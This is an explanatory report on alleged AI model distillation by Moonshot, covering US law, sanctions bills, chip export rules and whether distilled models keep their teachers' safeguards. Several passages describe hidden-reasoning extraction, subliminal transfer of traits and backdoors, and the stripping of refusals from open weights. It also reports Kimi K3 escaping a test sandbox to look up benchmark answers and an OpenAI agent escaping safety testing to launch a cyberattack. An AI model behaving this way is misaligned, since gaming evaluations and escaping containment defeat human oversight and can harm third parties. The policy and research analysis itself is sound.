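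Ordinary replies are a weak basis for a trade-secret claim because Google gives them to any customer who asks. The best argument for including them is that a distiller with thousands of accounts can learn far more about a model than a normal customer could. *Compulife v. Newman* gives this argument some support. Compulife sold life insurance quotes from its database. Anyone could look up a quote online, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough to compete with the company, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta let the trade-secret claim proceed.

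Sokhansanj doubts that this precedent applies to distillation, partly because the case also involved allegations of copied software code. Another difference is that someone who collects enough quotes ends up with a copy of the database, but Moonshot could not get a copy of Gemini's weights however many replies it collected.

The legal case is stronger for hidden reasoning traces, because developers deliberately withhold them and experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that they are valuable for training. Sokhansanj wrote in July that access to full non-public reasoning would change the analysis, but that there was no evidence that distillers had it. That last point is now out of date, since Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot had extracted Claude's hidden reasoning, and one extraction method worked on GPT-6 Astra in more than half of OpenAI's tests.

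Moonshot could reply that it only sent prompts and read the responses, which is a kind of reverse engineering. It could also argue that a company whose model reveals its reasoning half the time hasn't taken reasonable steps to protect it. Courts haven't ruled on either point. In one recent lawsuit, the plaintiff claimed that tricking a model into revealing information was trade-secret theft, but the parties settled before the court decided.

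Google's claim would depend largely on whether Moonshot obtained Gemini's hidden reasoning traces or only its answers, and Reuters' source did not say which. Meta would have no claim based on hidden traces for Muse Glimmer, because anyone can download the model and read its reasoning.

### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may be the most applicable law if Moonshot used false accounts. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access.

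Breaking a website's terms usually doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had not broken this law, because he was allowed to search the database, whatever his reason. By the same reasoning, a Gemini customer who trains a competing model on the replies breaches Google's terms but probably doesn't commit a computer crime.

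Evading a block is different. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's details to pass the identity check on a public state website. That precedent would fit a distiller who used stolen login details better than one who invented a customer and paid for access.

Google could strengthen its position by telling Moonshot in writing not to use Gemini. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held Power Ventures liable for continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook sent it such a letter and blocked its network addresses. If Moonshot opened new accounts under false names after a similar warning, it could hardly claim to have misunderstood the terms.

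*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in the legal journal Just Security, suggests that computer-misuse charges may fit better than trade-secret charges but would be difficult to enforce against people in China. A company can bring its own civil case if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year. This threshold is easy to meet because the cost of investigating the intrusion counts, but the law isn't designed to compensate a company for customers lost to a better competitor.

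Resellers may be easier targets. CNAS says some of them are probably breaking US criminal law, since using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and handling the payments could be money laundering. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The complaint was about deepfake images rather than distillation, but distillers buy access from similar services. CNAS warns that operators can start again under a new company name.

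### What the US government has done

Government action has mostly consisted of information sharing, threats and unfinished legislation:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Would it penalise distillers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | White House memorandum on adversarial distillation | No | Issued |
| 5 June | Presidential memorandum on AI and national security | No | Issued |
| July | Threat of sanctions and export restrictions | Yes | Apparently not carried out against Moonshot by mid-November |
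| April onwards | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | It would allow sanctions | Approved by a House committee, apparently not passed by mid-November |
| October | AI Cyber Defense Act | No | Proposed |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed the April memorandum, NSTM-4. It commits the administration to telling US companies what it knows about distillers, helping them coordinate and developing best practices with them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It promises only to "explore a range of measures" for punishing distillers. Kratsios also conceded that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. US security agencies gave distillation more weight in September, calling it the core of Chinese companies' AI development.

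In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI and mentions distillation in one paragraph. It gave officials, including the head of the NSA, 120 days (until 3 October) to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' models from threats such as "malicious distillation attacks". The partners may share intelligence, test defences together and vet staff.

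Competition law has complicated this cooperation because lawyers worry that rivals who exchange information, even only about fraudulent accounts, could face antitrust claims. Just Security says courts would probably allow such narrow sharing, but that cautious company lawyers are likely to limit it until the government issues guidance, as US regulators did for cybersecurity in 2014. New guidance would be a small change, but it could well matter more than a lawsuit, since only the companies' own defences have reportedly slowed Moonshot so far.

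### Could sanctions stop Moonshot?

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods, software and technology. The government can add a company without proving a case in court if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is involved, or poses a significant risk of being involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

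Z.AI's example suggests that listing Moonshot wouldn't be enough. The US government listed Z.AI in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu. The company has continued to release strong models, and Anthropic alleges that it tried to distil Claude Fable 5 in 2026. CNAS identifies a legal gap that helps explain this. The Commerce Department doesn't treat API access to a model as an export that the list controls, so the listing may not stop an American company from answering Z.AI's requests.

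Blocking sanctions would be much harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze a foreign company's US assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Moonshot would lose its American customers and any chance of a deal with US cloud companies. Its planned Hong Kong listing would also be much harder to sell to investors. It could still train Kimi on outputs it had already collected, or buy more from resellers willing to take the risk.

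Such sanctions would also hurt American companies that build on Kimi, such as Cognition. Just Security notes that they would raise hard questions about Chinese open-weight models that US firms have already put into their products. Its earlier article therefore recommends escalating in stages, starting with the Entity List and reserving full blocking sanctions for companies that don't stop. Each stage would have clear conditions for lifting the penalties. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth metals, which the United States can't easily replace.

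The government's reluctance seems mainly political. In June, a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to list the Chinese developers implicated in distillation on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, published in the *Brown Political Review*.

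### What Congress has proposed

The most important bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still calling for Congress to pass it. Its supporters may attach it to the annual defence bill, or it will need to pass both houses on its own. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts its cost at about $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

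The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would turn some breaches of contract into grounds for sanctions. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission to train or improve another model. The distiller must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. A Chinese company that used Gemini under its own name to train a rival model could therefore meet the definition just by breaking Google's terms, which prohibit using Gemini to develop competitors.

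The main weakness in the evidence against Moonshot is that a developer's logs don't show what a customer did with the replies. Officials could address this by inferring the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and timing. But that inference could be wrong, because a company that sends Gemini thousands of similar coding problems might be comparing it with Kimi rather than training Kimi on the answers.

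The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could block their property but wouldn't have to. A committee of agencies would also have to vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List. In the bill's original text, this vote covers only companies identified after the government's first assessment, which could take 180 days. If the bill became law in that form on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June. Anything Moonshot did in November 2026 could still lead to blocking sanctions, but it would not by itself require a vote on listing the company.

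The bill covers only closed models, so it wouldn't apply if Moonshot had downloaded Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4 and trained Kimi on their outputs.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports critics' concern that the bill's definition depends too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will. Meta revised its API terms several times between July and October, and under this bill each revision could have changed who was liable to sanctions. The critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists. In the September advisory, US agencies accused DeepSeek of training models on others that didn't yet exist, which shows why such a summary would be useful.

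A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define "distillation attack" so that the term excludes the normal sharing of open models.

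Congress may go further. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report recommending imposing costs on "illicit extraction". The committees also found that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best US models. Sanctions on Moonshot would therefore have opponents in the United States.

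### Nvidia, Meta and the Chinese government

Some large American companies want any new rules to be narrow. On 24 July, two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Nvidia published its letter defending legitimate distillation, which Microsoft and Meta signed. The letter also backed measures against unlawful extraction, so it didn't defend what Moonshot had allegedly done.

Meta signed the letter while forbidding customers to distil its closed models into competitors. Four months later, Reuters' source said Moonshot had begun distilling Meta's models. Microsoft has also taken both sides to some extent, since it signed the letter and helped found the Frontier Model Forum, which describes unauthorised distillers as malicious. Both companies had commercial reasons to sign. Meta was about to release Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from its own Muse models, and Microsoft sells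 access to many developers' models.

The White House accepts the same distinction in principle. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in producing smaller, more efficient models, and objected only to covert, large-scale distillation. The disagreement is over how to write a rule that prohibits the covert kind without restricting the legitimate kind. A test based on false identities would be fairly clear, but one based on the volume of requests or the wording of a contract could affect many ordinary developers.

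China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the US agencies' advisory had no factual or legal basis. The legal claim has some merit, because American lawyers also doubt that distillation is theft under existing law. The factual claim is weaker, because China has pointed to the lack of published proof but has not offered any evidence about what Moonshot did, which Moonshot's records could supply.

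### Did US developers do the same thing?

Many critics accuse the American companies of a double standard, since they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. After Anthropic's accusation in February, Musk asked how the Chinese companies dared "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders".

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes this argument at length. A group of authors sued Anthropic, alleging that it downloaded about seven million pirated books as training data. In June 2025, a California court found that training on legally obtained books could count as fair use, which requires no permission, but it let the claims about the pirated copies proceed. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that September.

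The Fudan article also points out that Western researchers have openly distilled others' models. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots, were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In March 2026, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor released a model, Composer 2, without saying it was built on Kimi K2.5. The company admitted this after developers found Kimi's name in the model's technical data.

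The Cursor example is less damaging than it looks, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. Cursor should have given credit, but it didn't need false accounts to get the model. The equivalent for Moonshot would be training Kimi on Muse Glimmer. The pirated books are a much better comparison, because Anthropic allegedly took something it knew it should have paid for.

Just Security answers the charge by saying that the Chinese companies deliberately evaded access restrictions with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which is different from collecting text from public websites. This distinction holds for most web pages but not for pirated books. Just Security also argues that authors can sue American developers in American courts, whereas Chinese developers are largely out of reach. The $1.5 billion settlement supports this point, though many other authors,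 artists and news organisations are still waiting for rulings in their cases.

Just Security mainly argues that the US government has a duty to keep advanced capabilities away from China's military, whether or not American companies behaved well. This duty would justify government action even if Anthropic, Google and Meta had no moral standing to complain. But the argument holds only if distillation gives Chinese developers capabilities they would otherwise lack, and nobody has measured how much Kimi gained.

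Until somebody does, Sokhansanj wants US officials to concentrate on fraudulent access. The concern is that a broad ban would stop anyone from learning from the largest developers' work, while those developers could still learn from everyone else's. Smaller American companies would have to obey it, but a Chinese company with a network of false accounts might evade it.

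## Does a distilled model keep its teacher's safety training?

A student model learns from its teacher only what the collected replies show, and distillers have little reason to collect refusals, so it doesn't automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards. Government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That doesn't show distillation was the cause, because Moonshot decides how much safety training Kimi gets and publishes weights that anyone can alter.

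### The safety argument against distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that models built through illicit distillation probably won't keep the safeguards that stop people using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It added that if the distiller publishes the model, dangerous abilities spread beyond any single government's control. In a brief dated the same day, the Frontier Model Forum went further, saying that a distilled model can code well but picks up "little, if any, of the safety training" its teacher had. The Forum describes no experiment to support this.

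OpenAI made the same case in November. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*, by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), summarised OpenAI's argument that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its guardrails, so hackers can use the copy to write malware that the original would have refused to write. OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces supports only the claim about abilities. Student models trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, but those results don't show whether any of them learned to refuse requests.

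Even if a teacher refuses harmful requests, training on its other answers can make a student more dangerous. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of research papers, describes work by MATS, Anthropic and Scale AI on fine-tuning open-weight models with the outputs of safeguarded ones. The fine-tuning closed part of the gap in harmful abilities between the open-weight model and frontier models, and stronger teachers closed more of it.

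### Why the safeguards stay behind

A commercial model's safeguards are partly in its weights and partly in the service around it. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, then adds classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and watches for abuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this combination of training, deployment and monitoring measures "defence-in-depth".

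Distillation can't copy the service's classifiers, because they are separate programs. When a classifier blocks a request, the distiller gets an error message or a refusal and learns very little about how the classifier works.

Trained refusals are different because a student model can learn them from its teacher's replies. A student trained on 50,000 dangerous requests, each followed by a polite refusal, would learn to refuse similar requests. But according to Anthropic, Moonshot mostly asked Claude about coding, data analysis, tool use and vision, where refusals are rare. If Claude had refused one in a thousand of the 3.4 million requests in Anthropic's first accusation, Moonshot would have had 3,400 refusals. It would probably have discarded most of them, since a refusal would fail a coding task's tests. Training on the remaining replies, which all do what the user asked, might weaken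 refusals the student had already learned.

A developer can use a teacher to train restrictions into a student. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. DeepSeek could have collected Claude's refusals of malware requests in much the same way. The safety behavior a student learns therefore depends heavily on what its developer asks the teacher for.

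### What tests of Kimi found

The most useful public test of Kimi's safeguards comes from two government bodies that evaluate AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published their first results on 23 July, a week after K3's launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

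K3 was worse at hacking than the best US models. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scored 32% for progress towards working exploits, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

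The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. K3's one success suggests it could attack a small, poorly defended company if someone gave it a way in.

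UK AISI and CAISI didn't publish a refusal rate, and they tested only hacking, so the results don't show whether K3 would help with biological weapons. They also didn't compare K3's safeguards with its rivals'. They switched off the US models' service-side safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and those models then carried out the attacks too. This suggests that much of the public's protection from a US model's hacking skills is outside its weights, so a student model couldn't learn it through distillation.

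The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking. This is plausible, because a teacher that refuses hacking requests provides few examples to learn from. Z.AI reportedly gave up on distilling Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills for this reason. If the same thing happened with K3, the teacher's safeguards limited what K3 could do without teaching it to refuse. But K3 was also behind the best US models on many other tests, so it may have been less capable overall.

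An earlier evaluation measured political censorship instead of resistance to misuse. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in several languages. On average, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and its answers in English agreed with about 7%. The Chinese-language figure was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. K2 Thinking is unlikely to have learned this censorship from an American teacher. It more likely came from Moonshot's training choices or from the Chinese text in the model's pretraining data.

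A model can also be unsafe without anyone misusing it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Models that aren't suspected of being distilled can escape too. Reuters reported in July that an OpenAI agent had escaped during safety testing and carried out a cyberattack.

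### The hacking data Moonshot removed

Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. As its own safety measure, Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

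Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had to take control of software such as the Linux kernel by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. It received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. These are the results from Moonshot's in-house test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
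| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and the removal lowered it by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

The scores don't mean that K3.1 Pro could break into 81% of real targets. Moonshot's tasks all required arbitrary code execution, and K3 solved a third of them, but it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution for any of the 41 flaws in the government test. Moonshot's tasks were presumably easier, and Maier says the models had three attempts at each.

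The small effect is not very surprising, because much of hacking is ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails, write a program and fix its own mistakes. Moonshot wanted to keep all of these abilities. The overlap is also a problem for anyone hoping to distil only harmless skills. If Moonshot did rely heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for K3.1 Pro, as The Information reported, even replies about everyday coding could have made K3.1 Pro better at hacking.

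Removing data makes the model worse at an attack but doesn't teach it to refuse. For an open-weight model, removal has an advantage over refusal training, because someone who downloads the model can train away its refusals fairly easily, while restoring a missing skill takes suitable data and more compute. Removing more data would have made better use of that advantage, though it might also have made the model worse at coding.

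Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard allows an open model to be very good at hacking as long as a closed one is better. The removal also put Kimi below DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test, where Kimi would otherwise have ranked higher.

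Moonshot may have had other reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws, though no public evidence links the draft rules to Moonshot's decision.

Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. There is some evidence for this. In July, Reuters reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to contain the escaped OpenAI agent's attack because the guardrails on American closed models were too strict for that work.

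### Is distillation to blame for weak safeguards?

A developer can still train a distilled model to be safe. A company that distils its own model can train the student to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, as it did with the teacher. Moonshot could do the same with Kimi, whichever company's outputs it may have used.

Whether a distilled model keeps its teacher's safety training depends partly on the developer's money and chips. Industry observers told Reuters that many Chinese labs lack the compute for extensive safety training and concentrate on improving capabilities. Chinese developers must also pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model, which gives them a strong reason to work on political censorship. K2 Thinking's results fit this explanation, because the restrictions it had learned were the ones that mattered to Beijing.

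Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards further, however the developer trained it. A person running Kimi on their own machines can skip any filter and retrain the model to stop refusing, and Moonshot can't recall the weights. China's reviews don't cover changes that people make after release. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, warned at a Chinese AI forum in July that releasing open-weight models is irreversible and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

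The difference between a service and its weights also affects safety tests. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 in two setups. One used Moonshot's own service, with its filter active and the model's reasoning turned on. The other ran the official weights on another company's machines, with no such filter and with reasoning turned off. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the reasoning, the filter or both.

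To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher would need to compare two models with the same base model and the same safety training, only one of which had been trained on a competitor's outputs. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Kimi. Without one, Moonshot's priorities and the open weights explain Kimi's weak safeguards at least as well as distillation does.

The US companies' argument is stronger as a point about speed. If a teacher's outputs help Moonshot build a capable hacking model months earlier, the model may be available for download before defenders are prepared for it. How much this matters depends on how much distillation adds to Kimi.

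The argument also has little to do with permission. Moonshot is free to train Kimi on the outputs of Meta's Muse Glimmer, but those outputs would teach Kimi no more about safety than the same text collected through fake accounts. If the worry is dangerous open models, it makes more sense to test each model before release, whatever its training data. Bengio proposed something like this, in which developers would share only models below a certain level of risk.

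### Can traits pass through unrelated data?

A student model can sometimes acquire its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. If safety traits transfer in the same way, a student might inherit its teacher's caution, or a hidden flaw, from ordinary coding data.

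Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. While a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the activations in a particular direction, which the researchers measured by comparing them with and without the instruction:

v = average over prompts x of [h(cat instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

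Here h is the model's activations and v is the direction of the shift. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When a copy of the same model trains on those numbers, the easiest way to predict them is to shift its own activations in nearly the same direction, and it ends up preferring cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared.

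This also explains why the teacher and student usually need to start from the same base model. Two models trained separately represent "cat" with different patterns of activation, so the traces one leaves in the number sequences it writes have little effect on the other. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated open-weight models. Shifting OLMo's activations towards a trait made it worse at predicting number sequences that Qwen had written with the same trait.

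Later work suggests that the effect is fragile even between copies of the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition whose size depends on a setting called rank. In one experiment, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when the student was tested without the system prompt used in training.

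The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. Moonshot presumably trains all the weights of its flagship Kimi models, so hidden transfer is less likely in them. However, both teams used small models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

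When the effect occurs, it can extend beyond the original trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, using data that included Python code and worked math problems. Students often came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, and this shift was sometimes larger than the shift towards the favourite itself. Every teacher and student in that comparison shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier studies had also passed on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

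### What Kimi could learn from Google or Meta

Moonshot pretrains its own base models, so Kimi doesn't share one with Gemini, Gemma or Muse. On current evidence, Kimi is unlikely to pick up Google's or Meta's safety training, or any hidden flaws in their models, from unrelated coding data. Subliminal learning is more of a concern when Moonshot trains Kimi on the outputs of its own earlier models. For example, K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so any training data K3 wrote for it would have come from a model with the same base.

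Kimi can still learn traits that are visible in the text. K3 seems to have picked up some of Claude's writing style, and it could likewise learn to warn users before running a risky command if the teacher's replies often did so. But Moonshot's filtering would have to keep those replies, and its later training would have to reinforce the habit.

Because Gemini is a closed model, Google can refuse dangerous requests or ban the accounts that send them, which keeps some harmful material out of a distiller's dataset. Muse Glimmer is open-weight, so Meta can do neither if Moonshot runs it on its own machines. Moonshot could even train away the model's refusals before collecting its answers. Distilling Muse Glimmer, which Meta's licence permits, is therefore subject to fewer safety controls, although a distiller would also gain less from it because it is a much weaker model.

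## Could the new US chip rules delay the next Kimi model?

The rules will probably delay Kimi K4, but the reported delay to mid-2027 is based on the assumption that Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, which the rules don't require. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent more than a small amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The amount permitted without a licence is too small to train a model like K3 in a reasonable time.

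### What the rule requires

Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips used to be able to rent them legally in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls for the Commerce Department, advised in 2009 that its rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Beijing company could therefore use a data centre in Malaysia to train on chips that nobody could legally ship to Beijing. Announcing the new rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way.

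BIS did this mainly by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so Moonshot can't avoid the rule by renting through an office in Singapore.

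"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. Nvidia sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, so 330 would fill fewer than five racks.

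A cloud company can't get around the limit just by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites connected so that they share work and data as a single system. Training one model across several sites would need this kind of connection, since the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

The two law firms describe the limit slightly differently. Wiley refers to compute provided to "an entity" and Morrison Foerster to compute provided to "companies". If the limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, Moonshot might have to share those 750 H100s with Alibaba or DeepSeek.

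BIS also now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The requirement makes it harder for other operators in those countries to expand.

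### What Moonshot can still rent

Moonshot can still rent compute below the limit, or above it from a data centre with a licence. The White House has publicly accused Moonshot of theft, so BIS seems unlikely to grant licences for data centres that serve the company. The rules also exempt the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, but this doesn't help Moonshot train Kimi.

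Existing contracts don't end immediately. A data centre that was already providing significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". An operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips might risk this and keep Moonshot as a customer. But most operators want more chips, and losing access to Nvidia would cost them far more than losing one tenant.

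Some suppliers have gone further than the rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they won't supply chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. These sellers would refuse to supply a neocloud that rented 500 H100s to Moonshot, even though the rule would allow the rental.

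Investors seem cautious too. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). On 4 December, SemiAnalysis' *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) described suppliers and capital markets as "putting the brakes on anything related to China". Moonshot could therefore lose compute it is still allowed to use.

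BIS may still change the rule, but Moonshot can't plan a training run on the assumption that it will. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster highlights the limit and the method of adding up linked sites as issues companies should raise.

### How much training fits under the limit

A rough calculation shows how restrictive the limit is. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

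C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need 116 days to pretrain K2. 330 B200s would take about the same time, because the rule is based on processing power rather than the number of chips.

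K3 is much larger. K3.1 Pro, which has the same total size and started from K3's weights, uses about 104 billion parameters per token. The table uses the same figure for K3, but this is an assumption, as is the amount of text K3 trained on. Both figures for K4 are guesses.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Time on 750 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
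| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 116 days | 970 |
| Kimi K3, with as much text as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 377 days | 3,100 |
| Kimi K3, with twice as much text | 104 billion | 31 trillion | 754 days | 6,300 |
| A possible Kimi K4 | 200 billion | 40 trillion | 5.1 years | 15,600 |

Moonshot could therefore still pretrain another K2 under the limit, but another K3 would take at least a year. To finish in 90 days, the K4 in the table would need about 21 times as many chips as the limit allows.

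Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly halve these times. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the rule's formula doesn't raise the chip's score for the extra speed. Even then, the smaller K3 run would take about six months. The table leaves out failed runs, experiments and post-training.

Moonshot could still use several small, separate clusters to test ideas on small models, filter training data or answer customers' requests, because none of these tasks requires thousands of chips working together. That could free its larger clusters, wherever they are, for training.

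### Where Moonshot gets its chips

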